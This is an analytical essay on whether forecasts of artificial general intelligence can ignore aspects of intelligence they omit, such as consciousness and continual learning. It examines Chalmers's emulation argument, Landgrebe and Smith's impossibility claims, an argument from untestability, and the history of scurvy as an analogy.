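# Whether forecasts of artificial general intelligence can ignore the aspects of intelligence they leave out

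## What forecasts leave out, and what it means to ignore it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Researchers have tried since at least the 1960s to predict when it will arrive, and their forecasts rely on a few measurable quantities, such as the computing power available to AI systems or the systems' test scores. People usually mean more than this by intelligence. They may mean conscious thought, good judgement, or whatever brains do that computer chips do not, and a forecast based on computing power includes none of these. People disagree about whether this omission makes the forecast worse.

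### AGI and the singularity

The definition of AGI just given is loose, though close to common usage. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition, among others, because a standard based on human abilities, apparently excluding physical tasks such as locomotion, is not really general. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) keep the human standard and make it precise. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, which they take from the psychology of intelligence testing and weight equally. They distinguish this from economic definitions and do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation.

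Whether an existing system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, grouped the leading definitions by what each counts as an achievement, then tested one claim against them all, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Given evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a ladder of capabilities, psychological test profiles or the efficiency of learning new skills did not, and the claim could not be settled under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so another researcher's results could differ in the details. Still, every forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on a definition,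 and two forecasters who disagree by decades may be predicting different things.

The singularity is a further step. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed every human in all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

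Writers have since used "singularity" in several senses. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adopts Good's moderate sense, in which AI systems design better AI systems until they far exceed human ability. He separates this from a loose sense, in which technological change becomes so fast that its consequences are unpredictable, and a strict mathematical sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense needs more than Good's argument supplies. If one generation of machines takes two years to design the next, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, then infinitely many generations fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). They would not fit into a finite time if the intervals didn't shrink. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth of this kind generally requires the time each round of improvement takes to fall rapidly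 towards zero, and calls that time a neglected parameter. From here on, "singularity" has the moderate sense. A forecast of AGI is not yet a forecast of the singularity, because someone could accept that machines will match people but doubt that they will go on to improve themselves very far.

### How a forecasting model works

A forecasting model calculates a date or a probability for AGI from measured quantities. These quantities are proxies for intelligence, which nobody can measure directly. In the simplest case, the forecaster measures a proxy at several times, extends the trend, and treats a certain level of the proxy as AGI.

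Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4, an AI system from 2023, a score of 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 57%, where 100% signifies AGI. These scores can be used to make a toy forecast, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not make one. The score rose 30 points in two years, or 15 a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take a little under three years, so the forecast is AGI in about 2028.

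A line through two points deserves no confidence, and this one also ignores a limit on the score. Both systems scored zero on one of the ten abilities, storing new long-term memories. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, so the total cannot exceed 90% while that one stays at zero. The line still passes 90% and reaches 100% because it is calculated from the total alone. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging itself, since an average lets strength in one ability make up for the lack of another. It proposes a family of scores with an adjustable setting, p. At p = 1 the score is the ordinary average, and lower values penalise imbalance more heavily. A forecaster who extrapolated a score with a lower p could start from the same test results and arrive at a different date.

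People extended trends in this way before there were computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams began in 1904 with the doubling rate of coal extraction, derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, and then extended the law to thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His measure of coal output was sound, but the step from coal to thought was weak, and every proxy involves a similar step. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy makes a related point about computing power, which grew roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without a proportional increase in anyone's happiness. People do not much value computing power for its own sake, and it is hard to turn it into things they do value.

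### What gets left out

An omitted aspect is a feature of intelligence that the forecasting model does not represent, whether or not AI systems have it. Forecasts also leave out wars, bans and changes of mind, but these raise separate questions, and Chalmers sets them aside as "defeaters". The omitted aspects that critics bring up fall into three groups.

Some of the aspects that forecasts leave out belong to a mind's inner life. The standard example is consciousness, and "real" understanding is often listed with it. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could reproduce a person's behaviour and still lack a mind. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, observes that writers on AGI often treat the question of machine consciousness as open or even irrelevant. "Understanding" is more ambiguous. A critic who denies that an AI system understands physics may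 mean that nothing in it grasps the subject as a person does, however good its answers are. Or the critic may mean that its answers will go wrong once problems stop resembling the ones it has encountered before. A suitable test could check this second claim, because it is a prediction about performance.

Forecasts also leave out some abilities. One is continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training ends. Another is judgement about which problems are worth pursuing. Tests normally use problems that somebody has already chosen, so a high score is little evidence of this judgement, and the list of ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues does not include it. This omission might matter more for the singularity than for a single impressive product, because a machine that designs better machines without human help has to decide what to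 try next.

The last group is the biological and physical detail of the brain. Good thought some of it necessary. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he held that designing such a machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both. He also offered a theory of how groups of brain cells embody memory and meaning, which he believed the machine would also need to embody. Muehlhauser, in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, written with Anna Salamon, allows for an "opaque" AI, a messy ensemble of parts that its own makers do not understand, which Good's requirement would rule out. The same draft also considers copying a brain into a computer. There the detail matters a great deal, because a copy that had to include proteins would take more resources and technical development than one that stopped at the network of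 nerve cells. So the same biological fact can be irrelevant to one forecast and central to another, depending on the route to AGI that the forecaster has in mind.

### Whether AGI will come, and when

Whether AGI will ever arrive and when it will arrive are separate questions, though disputes about omissions often conflate them. Chalmers separates them in his argument. His first premise is that there will be AI of at least human level, and "before long" is a separate qualification, which he stretches to mean "within centuries". He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but in 2010 he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He also distrusted dates drawn from hardware trends because they left out what he saw as the main obstacle, finding the right algorithms, which faster chips do not supply. That omission did not change his belief that human-level AI would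 eventually arrive.

Roger Penrose's objection to AI shows the same division between whether AGI will come and when. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computation can reproduce. Chalmers answers that the idea of a singularity doesn't require a conventional computer, and that engineers could in principle build a machine that exploits those processes too. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that AGI will come, but it doesn't support a date extrapolated from the growing power of conventional chips. If Penrose were right, those chips would never be enough, and the forecast would omit the time needed to build the other kind of machine.

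Omissions are easier to ignore when a claim has no date. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in its present use in a 1983 article, where he was surer that the event would come than how it would. Fisher and Severini quote him as writing that the process could not yet be predicted but was also "not important". Muehlhauser and Salamon give a fuller argument. They compare the intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which can happen by many separate paths, so a block on one path need not prevent it. But a forecaster who wants to name a year has to say something about the path, since paths differ in length. If an omitted requirement takes thirty years to meet, AGI could still arrive eventually, but not by 2030. Only a requirement that nobody can ever meet, by any route, would rule out AGI.

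Omissions can also make AGI forecasts too late, for example when a forecasting model ignores the help AI systems give to AI research.

### How an omission can be harmless

Every forecast leaves out nearly everything, so pointing to an omission is not yet a criticism.

The plainest defence is that the aspect has no effect on the outcome. Consciousness is the usual candidate. If two AI systems would produce the same work in every circumstance, and only one of them is conscious, then a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do loses nothing by overlooking the difference. (Someone who builds consciousness into the definition of AGI will disagree, but is then forecasting something else.)

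A forecast can also safely leave out an important aspect of intelligence if its proxy already reflects that aspect's effect. A forecaster who extends a trend in test scores need not count improvements in algorithms separately, since better algorithms raise the scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, so one result helps predict the others. There is less reason to expect this of machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against placing AI systems on a single line of intelligence, because they are likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. GPT-5's scores fit that description, with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. A proxy can mislead even when it measures intelligence fairly. One reader who commented on Muehlhauser's *Draft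 of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* imagined a fair contest, with the AI system confined to a human body and cut off from any network, but doubted that the result would help anyone predict the future, because real computers have network connections and can easily draw more power.

If neither of these applies, the effect may still be too small to notice beside the forecast's own error, so a more precise forecast can leave out less. A ten-year delay would hardly matter to Chalmers's forecast of "within centuries". In the toy forecast, which put AGI just under three years after 2025, a three-year delay would double the wait.

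### The dispute

Some writers hold that the omissions do not matter. Muehlhauser and Salamon call consciousness and "understanding" "mostly irrelevant to the occurrence of a singularity", and Chalmers reaches a similar position by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. A demand for measurability can lead to the same view. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, for example, maintains that a definition nobody can measure "is not really much of a definition". Others think that something the forecasts leave out may decide whether AGI arrives, or at least when. Good partly belongs in this group, since he thought his machine would need to embody meaning and memory, and so does anyone who suspects that a missing ability will hold AI systems back however far their other scores climb. A narrower claim, which leaves open how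 much any particular omission matters, is that the lack of a test for something does not show that forecasts can ignore it. A rule about definitions fixes what will count as AGI, but a cause that nobody can yet measure might still determine whether any system meets a measurable standard.

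## The argument that only behaviour matters

Chalmers gives the most careful defence of ignoring the aspects of intelligence that forecasts leave out. He argues that people will be able to create human-level AI by copying the brain, which already has human-level intelligence. If he is right, people can build human-level AI without first working out what intelligence consists of, and a critic who names a missing aspect has to explain why a copy of the brain would lack it.

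### Copying a brain

Chalmers calls this the emulation argument. To emulate a brain, in his usage, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

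"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and defeaters are wars, bans and the like.

Chalmers bases the first premise on biology. Every organ appears to be a system of parts that interact according to laws, and the brain seems to be no exception. He bases the second premise on the claim that a simulation can follow physical processes to any degree of accuracy, down to the smallest scale, and on science's steady progress in understanding biological machines. The third premise is close to true by definition, since an emulation approximately reproduces human behaviour and Chalmers counts anything that does so as AI.

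Engineers who copied a brain closely enough would also reproduce its good judgement, without needing to know how judgement arises. Chalmers used this point in his 2012 reply to critics against the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who had held that designing a machine more intelligent than people requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that brute-force copying could come first, and the theory could follow once researchers had an emulation to experiment on.

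The emulation argument is a good reason to believe that human-level AI is possible, but it gives much less support to a forecast drawn from test scores. The copy would have good judgement because the brain has it, but a large language model is not a copy of a brain and might lack many things that a brain has. A forecaster who cites the emulation argument to dismiss omissions should therefore be predicting when engineers will copy a brain. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil relied on such an estimate when he predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists thought such estimates were too optimistic.

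Critics have disputed each of the three premises. Chalmers links the philosopher J. R. Lucas with the view that the brain is more than a machine. He links Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus with the view that no computer can emulate the brain, and Searle and Block with the view that an emulation might have no mind.

### Behaviour without a mind

Searle and Block accept that a machine might behave just as a person does. In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man in a closed room answers Chinese questions by looking up the shapes in a rulebook. His replies convince the readers outside that he understands Chinese, although he has no idea what any of them means. Block's 1981 example is a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anybody might say in a conversation of limited length, and looks up the right one. Block thought the machine clearly had no intelligence at all, even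 though it would converse well.

Chalmers sets both objections aside by stipulating that, for the purposes of the argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour and behavioural dispositions. He reasons that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

The argument that only behaviour matters succeeds against Searle and Block. If a machine designed a vaccine, the vaccine would protect people whether or not the machine understood any biology. The same holds for each step of an intelligence explosion, because an improved program would work better even if the machine that wrote it had no mind.

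Chalmers doesn't think Searle and Block are right, in any case. He thinks a system that duplicated a brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would be conscious and would understand. In 2012 he told Susan Greenfield, a neuroscientist who feared that AI would lack understanding, that the argument would still hold if intelligence were equated with understanding, since the same reasons support the creation of machines that understand.

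For copies of brains, then, Chalmers's stipulation is hardly necessary. Forecasts about other kinds of AI system depend on it more, and it is easy to infer more from it than it supports. A system's behavioural dispositions include what it would do in situations that have not come up, whereas test scores record only what it did in a few situations. So a critic can accept the stipulation and still expect an AI system to fail at unfamiliar work.

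The stipulation also defines only what is being forecast. It doesn't follow that a forecaster can ignore whatever produces the behaviour, as Block's machine illustrates. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^300 strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody will ever build the machine. A real machine that holds a good conversation has to produce its replies in some more compact way, and a forecaster who wants a date needs some idea of how hard that is to find.

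Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft called consciousness and "understanding" mostly irrelevant, and concluded that the arguments of Lucas, Dreyfus, Searle, Block and Penrose were no objection to a singularity. The published chapter (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012) describes such properties as "not required to build AI". The later wording is easier to defend, but it claims only that AI can be built without these properties. They could still affect when AI arrives, if building it without them takes longer.

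### Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus

Chalmers needs a different answer to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus because their objections concern behaviour. Each thinks that people can do something that a computer, or at least a certain kind of program, cannot.

Lucas's 1961 argument uses a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some statements unprovable. Lucas, quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), adds that these include statements "which we can see to be true". He treats a machine as a concrete instance of a formal system, so for any given machine there is a truth that he can see and the machine cannot prove. He concludes that he is not that machine. Penrose shares the core of this argument and adds, as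 *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) explains, that mathematicians ought to be able to know the procedures they use. If those procedures amounted to an algorithm, mathematicians could find the statement that it failed to prove.

The weak step in Lucas's argument is the claim that a person can see that the unprovable statement is true. The statement is true only if the system is consistent, and a person may be unable to tell whether a formal system complicated enough to match a human mind is consistent. The person then knows only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, which the system can also prove. Chalmers also rejects arguments of this type. Even if Lucas were right, failing to prove one peculiar statement would be a small gap in behaviour. A machine with that gap might still do most of the work of accountants, programmers and even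 mathematicians, and so count as AGI in the sense of doing nearly all intellectual work.

Chalmers replies to Penrose's claim about quantum processes that AI need not be a conventional computer. This reply also applies to Lucas. Because Lucas defines a machine as an instance of a formal system, his argument would not cover a device that used some non-computational process.

Chalmers took this further in 2012, when he replied to the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord. Bringsjord places human minds in a class of systems more powerful than any ordinary computer, and argues that AI can never leave the lower class. Chalmers answered that if nature contains non-computational processes, an ordinary computer with the right instruments could observe and manipulate them, and so have a more powerful machine assembled. He also doubted that the classes reveal much about intelligence, because mice, apes,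 ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the lower one if, as is usually assumed, brains do nothing a computer could not.

This defence of the claim that AI will eventually arrive is hard to fault, at least for anyone who agrees that the brain is a physical system. It leaves the date open, because someone would first have to identify the process and get it to work outside a living brain.

Something of the kind has already happened with Dreyfus's objection. In 1972 Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols, which was how most AI researchers of the time were trying to produce intelligence. Chalmers replied that the brain might still be a mechanical system that relies on other processes, such as those of connectionist networks, in which many simple units influence one another through connections of varying strength. Today's large language models are networks of this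 general type. They run on digital computers, so nobody had to invent a new kind of hardware, but researchers needed decades to make such networks work well. A forecaster in 1972 who extrapolated the speed of computers, and assumed that they would run rule-based programs, would have left out the change of method and the time it took. (Whether these networks supply everything that Dreyfus thought was missing is a further question.)

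Chalmers's view that software, not hardware, was the biggest bottleneck fits this history. His example of a date based on hardware trends was the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing.

In the 2012 reply, Chalmers also gave rough timescales for some of the omissions. Arkady Plotnitsky, one of the commentators, had suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said nobody should lean on the numbers. His conclusion that AI will arrive within centuries holds even with the hundred years he allows for embodiment.

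### Building what nobody can model

Chalmers's replies assume that engineers can reproduce what the brain does once they know enough about it. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that engineers can never know enough. In their view, people owe their intelligence to the brain and the rest of the central nervous system, which together form a complex dynamic system, and nobody can write a mathematical model of such a system that would let a computer do the same things. They conclude, without appealing to a soul or exotic physics, that AGI is impossible.

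*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026) restates the formal part of the argument, which concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. In each round a player's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40%, with equal chances. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so a player's expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once goes from $100 to $90 (100 × 1.5 × 0.6). In the long run almost every player's wealth shrinks towards nothing, so the average across players does not predict what will happen to any one of them.

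Landgrebe and Smith believe that human life is non-ergodic and lacks the recurring patterns that a statistician would look for. Machine learning researchers use a system's error on past examples to estimate its error on future ones, and the estimate is sound only if both come from the same distribution. If they do not, even excellent results in training and testing do not guarantee that the system will perform well on future examples.

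That is correct, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove failure. People also have only the past to learn from, with no guarantee, and they manage, perhaps because they adapt quickly to new situations. If so, the argument depends on whether machines can acquire the same ability, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't show whether they can.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the right model of a brain, though they do not deny that a computer could run one. A simulation from basic physics would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and would have to include the environment, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and would not predict an open environment. The number of particles is a strong objection to an exact copy, but Chalmers asked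 only for approximate patterns of behaviour. Prediction seems to be the wrong standard, because a person's brain also has only one history, and people cannot predict an open environment either.

Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and Smith's colleague at Buffalo, finds two meanings of "cannot" in Landgrebe and Smith's book. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, he calls them epistemic and logical. In the epistemic sense, no mathematics known today can model complex systems. In the logical sense, no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the logical sense, but their evidence supports only the epistemic one. Their example of a logical impossibility is the halting problem, for which there is a proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport points out that they offer no such proof, and that the opinions they cite from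 the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg are no substitute for one. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." His remark gives a reason to expect a very long wait, but it doesn't show that overcoming the barriers is impossible.

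Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs the model. He thinks most AI researchers would be satisfied with a machine that matched people's results by a different method, as a pocket calculator matches a clerk's sums. The machine wouldn't have to match any particular person, only fall within the range of human abilities. Engineers build steam engines even though Landgrebe and Smith themselves count these engines among the systems that resist full mathematical analysis.

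Evolution, which Chalmers uses in his second argument for human-level AI, may be a better example. It produced human intelligence without foresight, and therefore without a model of what it was producing, so intelligence can come about without such a model. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years and worked with living bodies, so it does not show that anyone can get the same result from a computer in a useful time. By 2012 Chalmers gave this argument only a secondary role. He was worried about the complexity of evolution and about a selection effect: intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved where they live, however rarely it evolves elsewhere.

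Training a neural network resembles evolution in one respect. Engineers choose a procedure for adjusting the network and supply the examples, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows. Landgrebe and Smith reply that computers run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that a large language model is simply a partial model of a complex system. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares partial emulations of the mind to weather forecasts.

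Anyone who makes the comparison with weather forecasting accepts that a partial model can be useful. Weather forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they reach, but sailors still use them and get a new one the next day. A machine at work could also look again and correct its mistakes, as people do with their own incomplete knowledge. Once both sides accept partial models, they disagree only about how good such a model can get, and neither side has proved its answer.

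Rapaport does not claim that present methods will be enough. In 2023, he thought that programs like ChatGPT could not really remember, reason or revise their beliefs, and he expected AGI to combine neural networks with other methods. On his view, AGI is possible but may depend on discoveries that nobody has made, which makes it hard to predict when it will arrive.

### Which outcome the forecast is about

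Rapaport remarks in passing that an AGI that failed to understand a pun might still "rule the world". Whether a shortcoming matters depends on what is being forecast. Landgrebe and Smith have in mind a machine that masters conversation and copes reliably with the open world, and almost any shortcoming would disqualify a system by that standard. But someone forecasting the effect of AI systems on office jobs can ignore many of the same shortcomings.

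An AI system that got full marks for everything on Hendrycks and colleagues' list except storing new long-term memories would score 90% and would not be AGI by their definition. Firms might still give it most of their office work, with written notes at the start of each task to make up for what it had forgotten, and the economy could change enormously. For a forecast of economic change, the missing memory is a drawback whose size depends on how much work the notes take to prepare and how often they leave out something important. Landgrebe and Smith concede in a footnote that large language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output, so an employer can profit from such a system while still needing reviewers.

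A machine could also meet a definition of AGI and have little effect. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so an emulated brain that needed a year to do a day's thinking would still count as human-level AI, though no employer would want it. An economic forecast therefore has to include speed and running costs, even though his definition does not.

Chalmers shows that the argument for a singularity does not need a general notion of intelligence. It needs only two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, in that systems with more of G can create systems with still more. H is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. Programming ability might be G, and a particular kind of reasoning might be H. If each generation of systems has δ times as much G as the one before, G grows a hundredfold in log_δ 100 generations, or about 48 if δ = 1.1.

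Which omissions matter then depends on how closely the self-amplifying capacity, G, is related to the other capacity of interest, H. Chalmers regards the strength of that relation as an open question, though he finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would rise with G than that happiness would. A forecast of ever better programs can leave out wisdom, unless continuing to improve them requires it, but a forecast that machines will govern countries well has to include it.

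In principle, a system with much less overall intelligence than a person could also start the process, if it was good enough at improving itself or at designing its successors. A forecast of the singularity could then leave out abilities that a definition of AGI requires. But Chalmers did not think it obvious that such systems will exist, and humans were the clearest case he knew of something able to amplify intelligence in this way.

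## Whether an untestable aspect can affect the outcome

Chalmers sets consciousness aside by defining intelligence as behaviour. A quicker argument needs no such definition. Nobody can test for consciousness, or for "real" understanding, so a forecaster has nothing to enter in the calculation and supposedly loses nothing by leaving them out. Written as premises, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can test for a certain aspect of intelligence.
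2. If nobody can test for something, it makes no observable difference.
3. The arrival of AGI is observable.
4. Therefore, the aspect makes no difference to whether or when AGI arrives.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Suppose the aspect did make a difference, because engineers needed ten extra years to supply it. AGI would then arrive ten years later, which is an observable difference, and premise 2 rules out any such difference.

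Premise 3 is fairly safe. People may disagree for years about whether an AI system counts as AGI, but they can see what work it does. Someone who includes consciousness in the definition of AGI could not observe its arrival, and would have to reject the premise. The argument's problems are in premises 1 and 2, and in the phrase they share.

### Two senses of "untestable"

"Nobody can test for it" may mean that the aspect is untestable in principle, because it has no observable consequences for any test to detect. Or it may mean that the aspect is untestable at present, because it has observable consequences but no existing test can detect them or separate them from the consequences of other things.

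Premise 2 is true by definition of whatever is untestable in principle, since something with no observable consequences makes no observable difference. But then premise 1 becomes very hard to establish. Showing that an aspect has no observable consequences would require showing, among other things, that it has no effect on the arrival of AGI. That is the conclusion, so the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove.

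If "untestable" means untestable at present, premise 1 is easy to establish, because someone only has to look for a test and not find one. But premise 2 is then false, because the aspect does have observable consequences, and the date of AGI may be among them. The argument looks convincing only if the reader takes "untestable" in this sense in premise 1 and in the strict sense in premise 2.

Philosophers can stipulate that an aspect of intelligence is untestable in principle, for example by imagining two systems that do identical work although only one is conscious. Consciousness has no effect on the work in this example because the example assumes that the work is identical. Whether this is also true of consciousness in actual people is disputed. If being aware of a problem helps people solve it, then consciousness has effects. Awareness may not help, but we can't conclude that just because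 we have no instrument for measuring consciousness.

### How a real cause can escape testing

In the simplest case, an untestable aspect has observable effects on the outcome, but nobody has an instrument to measure the aspect itself yet.

In other cases the only adequate test is to try to build AGI. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a question of this kind in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), when he wondered whether a computer a million times faster than his own would really be incapable of whatever his brain does. He remarked that so large a factor was "not even accessible experimentally" at the time, though he thought such a machine might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. Some requirement of general intelligence might likewise matter only in very large systems, or only over months of unsupervised work. Smaller and shorter trials would then reveal nothing about it,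 and forecasters would learn the answer only once the attempt to build AGI had succeeded or failed. If somebody builds AGI without the supposed requirement, then it was not required, but if the attempt fails, the builders may not know which of many things was missing.

It can also be impossible to separate a cause from other changes that happen at the same time. People who fall asleep lose consciousness and nearly all their capacity for intellectual work at about the same moment. Because sleep changes much else in the brain, this does not show whether the work depends on consciousness. Kurzweil made a related point about measurement in a reply to Lanier, discussed below. Researchers can match patterns of brain activity with people's reports of what they experience, but he thought that no device could definitively detect experience in another being unless its design assumed some philosophical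 view.

All three difficulties arose together in the history of scurvy.

### Lemons, limes and scurvy

Scurvy, which results from a lack of vitamin C, causes bleeding, weakness and eventually death, and it killed sailors in enormous numbers. In 1747 James Lind, a naval physician, divided twelve patients aboard HMS *Salisbury* into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment, such as cider, vinegar or sea water. The two who ate oranges and lemons did best, and one of them was fit for duty within six days. The navy introduced a daily ounce of lemon juice in 1795. According to Harriette Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953), the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780, but only two from 1806 to 1810.

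Nobody knew which ingredient of the juice cured scurvy. Acid was the obvious candidate, since anybody could taste it and a chemist could extract it. The naval physician Thomas Trotter reported in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (1800) that he had cured scurvy with crystals of citric acid, which worked as well as the fresh fruit. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so he was presumably mistaken about why his patients recovered. According to the BBC's *James Lind*, the belief in acidity led the Admiralty in the 1860s to try cheaper limes from a plantation in the Caribbean. Sailors already called lemon juice "lime juice", so the ration could keep its name when the Admiralty switched from lemons to limes.

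The crews of the *Alert* and *Discovery*, which left for the North Pole in 1875, suffered severely from scurvy by the end of their first winter, and an Admiralty commission failed to find a satisfactory explanation. A forecaster would have expected the crews to stay healthy, because everything that could be measured beforehand looked good. The expedition had plenty of juice, and the best comparison was the *Investigator*, which had gone to the Arctic in 1850 with a supply of juice and stayed remarkably free of scurvy for two very hard years.

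The *Investigator* had carried lemon juice and the later ships had carried lime. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reported how the two compared when Chick's laboratory tested them on animals during the First World War. Fresh lime juice had about a quarter of the potency of lemon juice, and preserved lime juice, the kind that ships could carry, was useless. The BBC gives limes about half the vitamin C of lemons, which would still have made fresh lime juice a poor substitute. Vitamin C, the omitted cause, had determined which crews fell ill decades before chemists identified it.

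In 1875 nobody could measure the cause of scurvy. Laboratories could not compare foods until the Norwegian researchers Holst and Frölich produced scurvy in guinea pigs in 1907. Definite symptoms may take four to eight months on a bad diet to appear, so a short trial at sea would have misled people, and in practice only a long voyage could test the ration. Armston-Sheret (2024), in *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*, notes that steam power had shortened many voyages and that diets had improved. Both changes made scurvy rarer whether or not sailors drank lime juice, which made it harder to tell whether the juice worked.

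Doctors then began to doubt that a missing substance was involved. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in a medical journal, describes an experiment in which the explorer Frederick Jackson and the physician Vaughan Harley fed tinned meat to three groups of monkeys. Those given meat from freshly opened tins stayed well. Those given sour-smelling meat from tins left open for days developed what looked like scurvy. A third group ate the sour meat with a daily apple or banana and fell ill less severely. The article leaves the question open, but presents the experiment as strong support for the theory that tainted food causes scurvy by slow poisoning, and against the theory that the victims lack a hypothetical ingredient of fresh vegetables. However, the milder illness of the monkeys that ate fruit fits the missing-ingredient theory, since apples and bananas contain a little vitamin C.

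The theory influenced what explorers ate. The organisers of Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which sailed in 1901, ruled out salt meat as too dangerous and worried about poisons in their tinned food. BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* reports that on Scott's last expedition, one of the surgeons still said of scurvy that, according to modern research, "lime juice only helps to prevent it".

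The history of scurvy is a counterexample to premise 2 for anything that is untestable at present. Lind's trial and decades of lemon juice use were good evidence that something in fresh fruit mattered, even though nobody could say what. Critics of AGI forecasts seldom have such direct evidence for the aspects they bring up, so the example is weaker as a guide to AGI.

### Lanier and Kurzweil

Lanier wrote his manifesto against a set of beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism" and attributed to many of his colleagues. One was that subjective experience "either doesn't exist, or is unimportant". He describes asking the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others like him whether experience isn't separate from anything measurable in a computer. They usually answered that experience is an illusion, which arises because one part of a machine has to model the rest. Lanier would reply that an illusion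 is itself an experience.

Ray Kurzweil was one of the people Lanier had in mind, but Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, agreed with him on this point. He thought that people dismiss experience precisely because science cannot measure it, and he called consciousness the most important question about what exists. He still expected that $1,000 would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain by 2020, and that the software would follow by about 2030. He expected the singularity, by which he meant here the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates the biological kind, in perhaps 2040 or 2050.

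This is consistent, since experience might matter more than anything else and still not affect the date. But Kurzweil has to assume either that machines can do the work without experience or that experience will come with the right machinery. His view seems close to the second, since he accuses Lanier of simply assuming that a computer cannot be as conscious as a brain. He needs an argument about minds and machines to support either assumption, because the fact that nobody can measure experience doesn't support one over the other.

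Lanier disputed the dates because of doubts about software, not because of his views on experience, and he asked readers to judge those doubts separately. He complained that programs break instead of bending, and that the work in many tasks grows faster than the machines' capacity to do it. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It had taken an hour ten years earlier, but now had to run overnight on a much faster laptop with far more to index. He saw no evidence that faster chips would overcome such problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

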